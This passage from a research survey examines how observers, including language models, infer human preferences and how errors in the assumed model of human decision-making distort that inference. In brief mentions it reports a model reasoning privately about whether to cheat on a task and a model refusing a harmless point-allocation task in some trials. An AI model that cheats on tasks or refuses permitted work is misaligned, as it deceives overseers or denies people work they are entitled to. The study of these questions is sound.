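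One commenter was surprised by Alice's confidence and thought an alien in her position should be too uncertain to act. Armstrong replied that her predictions of human behaviour might be excellent, perhaps better than our own, so whether she is overconfident depends on whether she has the right kind of philosophical uncertainty. This seems right to me. Accurate predictions would normally justify confidence, but here the rival theories can predict the same behaviour. She should be uncertain because humans may not resemble her species, and she has to include that doubt in her prior.

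Another commenter argued that the real problem is Alice's starting template. Any artificial agent needs some labelled examples of good and bad, and it could presumably learn from these which statements to trust. If its designers instead gave it a fixed model of a Boltzmann chooser and told it to find the best fit, they should replace the model. I agree that Alice's template is bad, but the story is still relevant because an agent that uses its own decision process as a prior gets its template from itself, and may have no reason to think the template is bad.

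Others proposed ways to test her theory. One was to find a fact that people have a motive to lie about and check whether their public or private statements match it. This would work for facts that Alice can check independently, such as where somebody hid the money, but she has no such check on what somebody wants. Another was to ignore what people say and study how they use scarce resources. Armstrong answered that an alien doing this might conclude that people don't want to be rich, since they pass up opportunities for profit that are obvious to the alien. The commenter suggested that people hadn't noticed the opportunities. That is plausible, but it is a further assumption about human attention. (Somebody else simply accepted that most people want to conform more than they want to be rich.)

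Another commenter disagreed that calm private speech is closer to people's real values, saying that people sometimes use emotion to express what they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong had already called the contrast a simplification. If humans disagree about this, it is a poor example of something Alice gets plainly wrong, though her reasons for ignoring correction would be the same in a clearer case. The story is a thought experiment, so it shows that such an error could survive evidence and conversation, but not how likely this is.

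### When a small error in the model stays small

Alice's model is badly wrong. Several researchers have studied models that are only slightly wrong, starting with Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Hong et al. measure a model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability. They first show that if actions can vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

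In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether he prefers low numbers or high ones. The observer assumes ordinary Boltzmann choice. The person does choose this way, except that when θ is below 0.001, a quirk multiplies his chance of choosing a number in one tiny interval by about a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, he will almost never choose from it even with the quirk, so the observer's model is nearly perfect. But suppose the only number the observer sees is 0.9, which lies in that interval. The observer concludes that he likes high numbers, while someone who knew about the quirk would conclude that he likes low ones.

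Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the action somebody observes, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their second result excludes it with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as the reward for chocolate rises, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches back. They then prove that:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

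The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the person now guarantees a lower ceiling on the error, but the ceiling can be very high. For a shortsighted person, their bound on the divergence is:

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the observer's discount factor and γ* is the person's. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 20. By comparison, a model that gives a fair coin a 99% chance of landing heads has a divergence of only about 1.6.

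Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In three small grid worlds, simulated people walked past lava and a stopping point worth 1 towards a farther goal of unknown value. Some discounted the future too steeply, and others underestimated the 30% chance of stumbling in the wrong direction. The observer misjudged the goal's value, but its error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the observer's model more like the imitated players, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

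These tests show that natural biases need not cause sudden, enormous errors. However, the observer inferred only one number in each test, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. It could not have concluded that a player wanted to crash, because that goal was not among the possibilities.

### Discount rates, noise and the set of possible goals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure reward errors differently. Hong and colleagues used the squared distance between reward parameters. This distance can be large when every reward is doubled, even though doubling doesn't change what anybody should do, and it is small between a reward function with very small values and the same function with every sign flipped. Skalse and Abate therefore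 use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

By this measure, a wrong noise level is harmless. If the person's β is 1 but the observer assumes it is 4, the observer infers rewards a quarter of their true size, but in the right order. This assumes that β is positive, since an error in its sign reverses the inferred goal, as in the cake example.

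A wrong discount factor is far more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the reward error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large. Suppose a person gains 90 points by entering a room and loses 100 by leaving it one step later. His discount factor is 0.9, so he counts the later loss as 90 and doesn't care whether he goes in. An observer with a discount factor of 0.95 would count the loss as 95 and expect him to avoid the room. To explain his indifference, the observer has to change the rewards. If all the amounts were a thousand times larger, the person would behave the same way, but the gap the observer had to explain would grow from 5 points to 5,000.

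They prove a similar result for an observer that is slightly wrong about where actions lead. Both results concern the worst case, and human rewards may rarely cancel so exactly. The researchers suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one stays in the set. Hong and colleagues' experiments strictly limited them in this way, so the two sets of results are compatible. Small modelling errors may do little harm if the observer already knows roughly what the person might want, but they can do unlimited harm if any goal is possible. An artificial agent that assumes people plan as it does therefore risks unlimited harm unless it also has a good prior over human values.

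People who are still learning a task raise a different problem. Hong and colleagues simulated them by stopping a program's training early, and again found no sudden large errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines the weaker assumption that the learner's average loss compared with the best option shrinks towards zero. This does not guarantee that an observer can recover all the learner's preferences. For example, someone who tries three dishes and settles on the curry has shown that he likes it best, but perhaps not how he ranks the other two.

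### Overlooked options and reversed goals

An observer interpreting a person's choice makes an assumption about which alternatives the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a plainer, cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that sees both packets and assumes the shopper did too concludes that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

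A test of errors like this used simulated grid worlds, with 24 cases for each kind of error. Regret was measured by comparing the robot with one that knew which options the human had considered. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. Crediting the human with extra options helped slightly when the human had chosen the best option, because that choice was in fact better than the extra ones.

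The averages were worse when the human had missed the best option. Average regret was 0.228 if the robot's list contained everything the human had considered, and 2.059 if the human had also considered options missing from the list. A single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the higher average, so these errors are usually small but occasionally very large.

The disasters happen because the robot judges a choice by comparing it with the alternatives on its own list. Suppose the shopper chose the flashy packet over a torn one. If the robot's list includes both of these and the cheap packet, it can still tell that he avoided something worse. If the list leaves out the torn packet, the flashy one is the worst option on it, and the robot infers that he wants a bad deal. In one of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a human took a long path through lava because the only other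 path he considered was slightly worse. The alternatives on the robot's list were all shorter paths with less lava, so it concluded that he liked both lava and long paths.

An artificial agent might easily misjudge which options a person considered. It could read every label on a shop's shelf and still not know that a shopper had considered borrowing some peanuts from his neighbour.

People may also notice an option but miss what makes it better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this can reverse an inferred ranking even if most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose the true values of three answers, A, B and C, are 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. This might happen if B's advantage over C is easy to see but A's advantages take careful checking.

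The standard model of such comparisons is a form of Boltzmann choice that uses the same β for every pair and fits one score per answer to all three results. At the percentages given here, Xing's approximation for nearly even choices gives A, B and C scores in the proportion 8 to 10 to 0, so B still ranks above A. B scores high because it beats C so easily, and the model cannot represent the fact that people found the other comparisons harder. An observer that examined every pair with equal care and assumed that people did the same would make this mistake, and more votes of the same kind would not correct it.

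There is weak evidence of this pattern in real data. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was cyclic, meaning no single set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.5%. The difference was less clear when he counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also came from different people using different prompts, which could produce cycles even without differences in attention.

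A laboratory task gives more direct evidence that attention affects choices. Twenty-five people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person responded about six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. Looking at a bar for one more second was associated with almost as large an increase in the odds of choosing it as the bar being one step closer to the target. The extra looking may not cause the choice, because people may look longer at a bar they are already about to choose. But if attention does have this effect when people choose between things they want, an observer that looks at everything equally will mistake part of the effect for preference.

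## Whether language models have a human-like case to project

A robot that learned only from its own rewards would have no reason to overlook a cheap packet of peanuts because the wrapping was dull. Language models learn from text written by people, much of which describes or contains such lapses. A model's choices may therefore resemble human choices closely enough to be some guide to what people want.

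### Choosing, predicting and inferring

Suppose somebody can take either $50 for certain or a 60% chance of $100. We can ask a language model which option it would take, which option most people would take, or what a woman who took the $50 wants. The model might choose the gamble, because it pays $60 on average, and still predict that most people take the $50. It might infer that the woman dislikes uncertainty, or that she wanted to gamble but was too afraid to.

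A model has a human-like case to project only if its own choices resemble people's. It can predict people's choices well even if its own are different, because its training data may describe how people gamble. Good predictions also don't guarantee a good inference about what the woman wants, since both explanations predict that she takes the $50. A model uses a self-derived prior only if the way it chooses affects what it infers, so testing its choices or its predictions alone can't show that it uses one.

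### The case for a resemblance

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued in a December 2025 talk that training on so much human writing gives a model human-like concepts, and that its preferences and personality can form around them. Evolution, by contrast, shaped creatures that had no concept of reproductive fitness that could become a motive. Training a model to be an assistant may draw out one of the many characters that human text makes likely, and human culture will have influenced that character.

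Carlsmith treats whether language models are human-like in this way as an open empirical question, but he finds it plausible that they will turn out to be alien because their cognition is built so differently from ours. He shows a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which the phrase "they parted illusions" keeps recurring.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that language models make decisions somewhat as people do. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared six models with people in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models used human-like shortcuts, but applied them more rigidly than people did and adapted more slowly when the situation changed.

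In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model to behave like people by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on human behaviour in 160 psychological experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that the resulting model, Centaur, matched people better than the original Llama or existing cognitive models, even on tasks outside its training data. This suggests that it learned something general about how people decide. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is more cautious about treating this match as a sign that Centaur works as human minds do, and argues that interpreting such results requires examining the training data carefully.

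Centaur is trained to give the answer that a person gave, so its choices are also its predictions of what people would choose. Someone could therefore use it as a stand-in for a human planner by describing a person with a particular goal and seeing what it chooses. But a model can learn to take the $50 as often as people do without learning whether they take it because they prefer it or because they lose their nerve.

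### Biases that appear when the experiment has a name

Models' training text includes famous psychology experiments and their results, so a model may reproduce a human bias because that text describes it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. The prompt either named the experiment or presented the same task as routine. The table gives the results for the textbook version of each task, where zero means no effect.

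| Bias | What the number measures | Not named | Named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | How often the model repeats a group's obviously wrong answer | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Framing | How much more often it takes the sure option when outcomes are described as gains instead of losses | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | How much more often it continues a failing project after money has been spent on it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
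| Anchoring | How far a suggested number pulls its estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

People are susceptible to framing even when nobody tells them the experiment is about framing. If gpt-oss-120B shows the bias only when the prompt names it, the model is probably reproducing descriptions of people from its training data. In the conformity task, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Bose leaves open whether the model recognises the experiment or treats its name as an instruction. In either case, the model does not make the human-like choice by default.

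When the anchoring task involved invented quantities, however, the model more or less repeated the suggested number, scoring 0.95 even when the prompt did not name the experiment. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the model had no other information. People fall in between, because a suggested number influences them even when they know something about the answer.

The model's choices also changed with its assigned personality. When the prompt named the framing experiment and described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the framing effect reversed to −0.32. If one sentence can reverse the effect, it is hard to say which choices count as the model's own case. However, except for the conformity results, these findings all come from one model.

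*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 classic studies on ten models, using several ways of telling each model whom to play. It scored how well the simulated participants supported the same conclusions as the human ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The best result was 0.53, from Gemini 3 Flash when it was given demographic details of the person to play, such as age and occupation. The best score for reproducing the sizes of the human effects was 0.265, compared with an estimated 0.93 for an ideal repeat of the studies with people. Larger models did not reliably do better.

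The models usually recognised the studies, so ignorance of the results does not explain these scores. Liu, Shang and colleagues suggest that models give the answer they expect from a participant, while a real group of people gives a range of answers. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models are more like one another than people are, and more cooperative. A model that treats itself as a sample of one can't tell from its own answers how much people differ.

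### Predicting that people will be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested choosing, predicting and inferring separately. For choosing and predicting, the researchers used 9,831 problems from a large collection in which people had picked one of two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers compared the answers with the simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

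Researchers asked models to predict one person's choice, estimate how a group would divide, and choose for themselves. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo's answers correlated with people's choices and with the rational rule. People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48.

| Task for GPT-4 Turbo | With people, immediate answer | With people, after reasoning | With the rule, immediate answer | With the rule, after reasoning |
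|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one person's choice | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Estimate how a group divides | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Choose for itself | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

When GPT-4 Turbo predicted one person's choice, reasoning brought its answers much closer to the rational rule but hardly any closer to people's choices. Its mean squared error even rose slightly, from 0.137 to 0.160, partly because its answers after reasoning were all-or-nothing. If 60% of people choose a gamble, predicting that everyone will choose it gives a squared error of 0.16, even though the model has identified the more popular option.

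GPT-4o's reasoned predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94, but an appendix on sampling settings gives only about 0.54 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact figure is uncertain. The prompts also stated that the aim was to maximise the dollars received, which could lead a model to calculate expected values. Some of the apparent belief in human rationality may come from this wording.

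Immediate answers were less rational, but not in the way people's choices are. The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate predictions. The best-fitting theory suggested that the model usually treated people as roughly rational but sometimes ignored the probabilities. Fitting the same theory to people's choices usually shows that they distort probabilities without ignoring them.

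### Inferring what somebody likes

For the third task, Liu, Geng and colleagues adapted an experiment that Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2017. Participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X over a bag of two other sweets is better evidence of liking X than taking X when nothing else was offered. In another version the items were electric shocks, and taking one shock to avoid two others is much weaker evidence of liking that shock.

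The models compared all 1,081 pairs of choices, and the researchers turned their answers into rankings. For a rational benchmark, the researchers assumed Boltzmann choice with a β of 1 and used Bayes' rule to infer how much the chooser valued each item. They then ranked the choices by the average inferred value of X, or by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite.

With sweets, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with both versions of the rational benchmark. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its rankings correlated at 0.95 and 0.94 with the two versions and at 0.97 with people's rankings. When it answered immediately, its correlation with people fell to 0.65. With shocks, where people's inferences differed from the rational ones, GPT-4o's reasoned rankings were closer to people's, correlating at 0.87 with their rankings and at no more than 0.74 with the benchmark.

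Liu, Geng and colleagues conclude that models match people's expectations of one another better than they match people's behaviour. This may explain why a model can seem to understand somebody and still predict them badly. But the high correlation does not show that the models, or the people, inferred preferences correctly. The choosers' real preferences were not available for comparison, and the task of ranking choices between sweets did not ask anyone to identify a lapse. When Evans and his co-authors asked people about a walker drawn to a donut shop, participants readily explained its behaviour by temptation. The ranking task does not test whether a language model would give the same explanation.

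The gamble experiments also lack a direct comparison with people's predictions about others. Liu, Geng and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. A cautious person expects others to be cautious too, but less so, which means people don't simply attribute their own choices to others. GPT-4 Turbo's choices and predictions, by contrast, followed the rational rule almost equally closely after reasoning. We would expect this if the model projected its own choices, but also if it had learned from economics textbooks both how to gamble and how people gamble.

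### False consensus in language models

The false consensus effect is a more direct test because it concerns how a person's own choice affects their estimate of what others would choose. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) used four stories from the original human study, including one about whether to write a term paper alone or in a group. They measured how much higher the estimates of an option's popularity were from those who had chosen it than from those who had chosen the alternative. Averaged over the four stories, the difference was about 8 percentage points for GPT-4 and Llama 2, 14 for Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral, and 19 for people.

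The gaps behind these averages differ widely between stories. Mixtral's gap was 40.5 points in a story about signing a form at a supermarket, but 3.3 in one about voting on space research. GPT-4 showed almost the reverse pattern, with gaps of 8.3 and 20 points.

The larger problem is that the choices were not the models' own. When Choi and colleagues let the models choose, most gave the same answer nearly every time, and GPT-4 chose to write the paper alone in all 40 trials. So the researchers had each model play a student and told it which option the student had chosen. The model may have been estimating what such a student would believe, without using any preference of its own. Choi and colleagues report only in a footnote that the effect also appeared when models chose freely and their choices varied.

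Changing the prompt also changed the gap more than we would expect if the estimates came from a stable preference. In the supermarket story, adding an argument for the opposite choice moved Claude's gap from 25.5 points to −29.5. An irrelevant argument raised Llama 2's gap from 1 point to 37. Asking GPT-4 to reason first almost eliminated its gap in the space research story, but asking it to reason and then reflect on its reasoning tripled its gap in the supermarket story.

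Newer studies have not settled the question. When Bose asked a model to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it, the model underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the reverse of the human effect. But the "others" were repeated runs of the same model, which nearly always agreed with one another. If 95% of runs choose tea and each estimates that 80% of others would too, they underestimate agreement by 15 points, even though 80% might be too high for people. Bose therefore calls the result an artefact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population. *HumanStudy-Bench* includes the original false consensus study, but its overall scores combine that study with 11 others, so they don't show whether this effect was reproduced.

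Even a clear effect would be harder to defend in a model than in a person. Dawes's argument justifies some projection when a person belongs to the group they are judging and knows little about it. A language model is not human and has read a great deal about humans, so its own choice should have little weight.

### Its own case or a description of people?

A model that chooses like people and also predicts them well may have learned both from the same text. More tests of these two abilities, even on better models, would not show whether the model's own choices influence its predictions about people.

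In a side experiment, Liu, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose between the gambles. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people had actually chosen. If GPT-4o simply attributed its own choices to everybody, it should have made the same predictions for both. It must have used what it had learned about monkeys, though it could still have started from its own choice and adjusted it.

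A better experiment would change how the model chooses without telling it anything new about people. Plunkett and colleagues have already given models new preferences by training them on examples of choices. Researchers could use similar training to make a model impatient, so that it halves the value of anything that is not immediate. The training examples would have to state what each outcome is worth to the model, because otherwise it might learn to dislike later outcomes instead of learning to discount them. The researchers would then measure:

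projection weight = change in the model's predictions about people / change in its own choices

Suppose the training raises the share of immediate rewards the model takes from 20% to 80%, and its estimate of the share people take rises from 50% to 65%. The weight on the model's own choices is then 15/60, or 0.25. If the estimate does not change, the model's predictions about people do not depend on this part of its decision process.

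The same model would also have to infer what somebody wants. In the earlier example of present bias, an unbiased observer that assumed the person planned the way it did became almost certain that the person valued the later outcome less than the immediate one, while an observer that allowed for the bias stayed close to even odds. Training the model to be impatient should therefore move its answer from near-certainty toward even odds if its inference draws on its own case, but should leave the answer unchanged if it relies on descriptions of people.

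The training might also teach the model that people in general are impatient. To check for this, researchers could train a second copy on the same choices but attribute them to a named stranger, then see whether its predictions about people change as much as the first copy's. They could also give a third copy reports of human impatience. If its predictions changed but its own choices did not, that would be evidence that the model can represent people's planning separately from its own. These checks matter because narrow training can have broad effects. Carlsmith mentions models that developed a generally bad character after training on bad computer code.

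### How further training may widen the gap

Developers usually want a model to make good decisions, but people often make bad ones. Liu, Geng and colleagues' results suggest how far models' choices may diverge from people's. Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's own choices and the rational rule from 0.42 to 0.91. When models used reasoning to predict people's choices, the correlation between their predictions and the rule was 0.57 for the smallest Llama model and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, and newer ones with more training in reasoning may choose even less like people, though these experiments can't confirm that.

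The researchers also suggest that editors remove mistakes from much of the text models learn from. They think training on human-written answers will make a model behave more like people, while training on human ratings may make it behave as people expect. They did not test either idea. Testing them would require giving the same gambles to one model before and after each stage of training.

Safety training can also make a model refuse to choose, which leaves it with no choice of its own to project onto others. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two arbitrary groups, without assigning it a personality, it refused in 14% of trials on the textbook version and in 24% when the prompt named the experiment. Its remaining answers showed some favouritism toward its own group, but nobody knows how it would have divided the points in the trials it refused.

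Developers can also train a model to choose more like people, as they did with Centaur. But the choices that help a model understand people aren't always the ones that help it advise them. An adviser that lets fear sway its choices as often as its clients do gives worse advice, while one that never does may misread a client who takes the $50. Liu, Geng and colleagues propose separate models for simulating people and for meeting their expectations. A single model might be enough if it interprets clients using what it has learned about people, because training could then improve its own decisions without making it expect the same decisions from clients.

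## Ways to detect and correct a wrong self-derived prior

An adviser that never feels fear may misread why a client takes the $50 and still predict correctly that he will take it again. Failed predictions can show that the adviser is wrong about how the client decides, but correct ones only confirm what he does, because many combinations of goals and decision processes lead to the same behavior.

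### Good predictions from wrong goals

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested several methods of inferring an agent's rewards from its moves. The simulated agents moved around grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Each method was scored on how often its inferred planner and rewards predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed places, and on how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The table gives the scores for an agent that planned optimally.

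| Method | Moves predicted | Possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner and rewards together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume a near-optimal planner and calculate exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that best predicted the agent's moves was almost useless for helping it, while the worst predictor was the most useful. Prediction scores were low partly because several moves are often equally good, so a method can predict a good move that the agent didn't choose. The best predictor also earned exactly 2.6% for all twelve kinds of agent in the study. This suggests that the program's rewards barely depended on the behaviour and that its planner accounted for nearly all of it, much like the indifferent planner.

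Imitation has the same limit even when the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. A learner can imitate an expert by matching how much of each feature the expert accumulates, without finding the expert's weights. An observer therefore needs information beyond forecasts of behaviour to correct a self-derived prior.

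### Starting from oneself and adjusting

People often know something about how another person differs from them. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) argues that people start from their own view and move away from it in small steps until they reach an estimate that seems plausible.

In one experiment, 96 students read about a man's experience, such as hating a comedian whom a friend had recommended. They then heard him leave a message calling the comedian hilarious, and judged whether a listener who did not know the background would hear sarcasm. Students who took their time expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 50% of cases with a negative background and 45% with a positive one, so they had almost entirely set aside what only they knew. For students given three seconds to answer, the figures were 66% and 28%. These hurried students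 also took longer to judge that the listener would hear the message differently from them (1,013 milliseconds) than that he would hear it the same way (820).

Rewarding accuracy had a similar effect. Students who knew which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi estimated, on average, that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. In an earlier test, 50% did. When the best estimate would win a $50 gift certificate, the average estimate fell to 54.4%.

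Another experiment suggests why people adjust too little. When the background made a message sound sincere, one group thought that 64% to 78% of uninformed readers could plausibly take it as sincere. A second group, asked for a single estimate, said 78%. When the background made the message sound sarcastic, the plausible range was 59% to 73%, and the single estimate was 61%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to the participants' own reading. Epley and colleagues note that a weighted average of one's own view and other information should fall nearer the middle. An artificial observer could calculate such an average and avoid stopping its adjustment too early.

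The agent would still need to know what to adjust for. The students knew exactly what the listener had not heard, but an agent that has never overlooked a cheaper packet of peanuts may not realise that a shopper could. Van Boven and his co-authors describe a similar process in how people judge others' emotions. People first estimate how they would feel in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. The adjustment cannot be relied on to correct a mistake in the first estimate, such as a buyer's wrong guess about what he would charge for a mug if he owned it.

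### Learning the planner from tasks with known goals

If an observer knows what somebody wants in some tasks, it can learn how that person plans and use this to infer their goals in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this on several kinds of simulated agent. Some discounted the future hyperbolically or saw only nearby rewards, and others misjudged the risk of slipping into a bad square. For each kind, they gave a program 8,000 demonstrations and the true rewards for 7,000 of them.

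The program's planner was a neural network that approximates the Bellman calculation. The program first adjusted the network until it turned the known rewards into the agent's moves. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted its estimates of the unknown rewards in the other 1,000 tasks until the network produced the moves observed there. Averaged over all the agents, acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the possible reward, compared with 79.7% when the program assumed Boltzmann choice and 67.0% when it assumed optimal choice.

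Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because the network planned imprecisely. For the optimal agent, an exact calculation earned 98.1% and the learned planner 86.9%, and they concluded that this loss far exceeded the benefit of learning people's biases. The full results in their appendix support a narrower conclusion, that precision mattered more than flexibility only when the agents' choices contained no random noise. For the six agents without noise, the exact calculation averaged about 96% and the learned planner about 87%. For the six noisy agents, the averages were about 48% and 92%.

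They also tested a version without any known rewards. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. This version averaged 86.4%, while the same procedure without that starting point earned 2.6%. An observer could start from its own planner instead of an optimal one, which would turn Epley and colleagues' account of human adjustment into an algorithm. The algorithm would have the same weakness if the starting point were too far from the truth.

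Both versions assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits and biases in different areas. Someone who plans her finances carefully may still start every essay the night before it is due. The first version also requires knowing the person's true goals in the training tasks. These can differ from the goals she was given. For example, a player told to land a spacecraft gently may prefer to crash it.

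In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) greatly improved on these results by not modelling the planner. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which they knew both. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of agent. It also worked when the behaviour was only a gesture, with a simulated robot arm reaching towards a place without picking up the object it was supposed to move there. Another program using the inferred rewards brought the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

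The network had learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a harder test, where the arm circled the wrong position, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the score for moving an object from 78% to 2%. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain technical conditions, the method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. This guarantee requires the behaviour to come from the same distribution in training and in use, so it doesn't cover a network trained on calm shoppers and used on hurried ones. If shoppers who want to smoke behave identically to shoppers who want to quit, the network can at best return an average of their rewards.

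### Trusting what people regret

Armstrong suggests assuming that people's feelings and expressions of regret are evidence of what they want. In *Normative assumptions*, he explains that an observer can use such an assumption to adjust its prior or to make an extra update when it hears the person speak.

A man who buys cigarettes on 95% of mornings may want to smoke and reliably act on that desire, or want to quit but usually give in to temptation. If both explanations predict the same purchases, an observer that starts with even odds could watch him for years and still have even odds. One morning, he leaves the shop and says, "I wish I hadn't bought these." If the observer assumes that a man who wants to quit would say this 80% of the time, and a man who wants to smoke 10% of the time, the odds that he wants to quit become eight to one, or a probability of 89%.

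Those two percentages reflect the observer's assumption that regret is usually sincere. The observer could not have learned them just by counting remarks, because it would first have to know which men want to quit.

Now suppose the man's wife hates smoking and is waiting outside, and he would make the remark 80% of the time whether or not he wanted to quit. The remark then carries no information about what he wants, so the odds should stay even. An observer that misses this will be 89% sure he wants to quit after one remark and 98% sure after two. It will then start hiding his cigarettes even if he enjoys smoking.

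A more careful observer might allow a 30% chance that he always talks this way to please his wife. One remark then raises the probability that he wants to quit to 72%, and ten raise it to 77%. Further remarks hardly change it, because a man who says this to please his wife will keep saying it.

In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. If we trust these statements, the person prefers the sword. However, they might be completely anti-rational, wanting the sword, wanting to lie about it, and failing at the lie every time. If the person also takes steps to get the sword, this explanation needs one planner for getting things and another for talking about them. Over many such cases, a preference for simplicity starts to favour the ordinary explanation.

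This advantage shrinks because sincerity depends on context. People thank a beloved relative for gifts they dislike, and some complaints about a gift are really about something else. A full list of exceptions would be complicated, so simplicity would be less useful for distinguishing values from biases. Armstrong also warns that a system relying on regret alone might just try to minimise regret. One reader imagined a person who regrets every choice, so we could learn nothing about their preferences from their regret.

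His second *Normative assumptions* post extends the idea to other things people say and feel. He considers people who change their offer for a product because they have just heard a random number, because the seller has complimented or insulted them, or because the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the first a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. He suggests that we judge these cases using stories about which emotions matter to us, and that we do not think random numbers matter. An agent that had never felt insulted might wrongly put all three in the same category.

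### Asking questions and accepting corrections

A question can draw a person's attention to something their behaviour left unclear. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a desk and keeps the cup upright, but moves it over a laptop. They may not mind the risk, or they may not have thought about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for more demonstrations focused on such neglected features.

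The robot gives each feature its own β, which describes how reliably the person's movements reflect what they want for that feature. In the first demonstrations, these values reflect what the person naturally paid attention to. In the later ones, β is high for the features the robot asked about and low for the rest. The method assumes that people attend to what the robot asks about and that the question does not change what they want, so the underlying rewards stay the same throughout. The researchers chose the high and low values of β using simulated human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β vary with the answers a person is judging, since the same person may judge one pair well and be misled by another.

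Combining questions with observation helps most when each resolves ambiguity that the other leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a version of this for different sources of data about rewards. It also finds that most sources from the same environment seem to leave similar ambiguities, so a robot may learn more by watching somebody at a second desk than by collecting another kind of feedback at the first.

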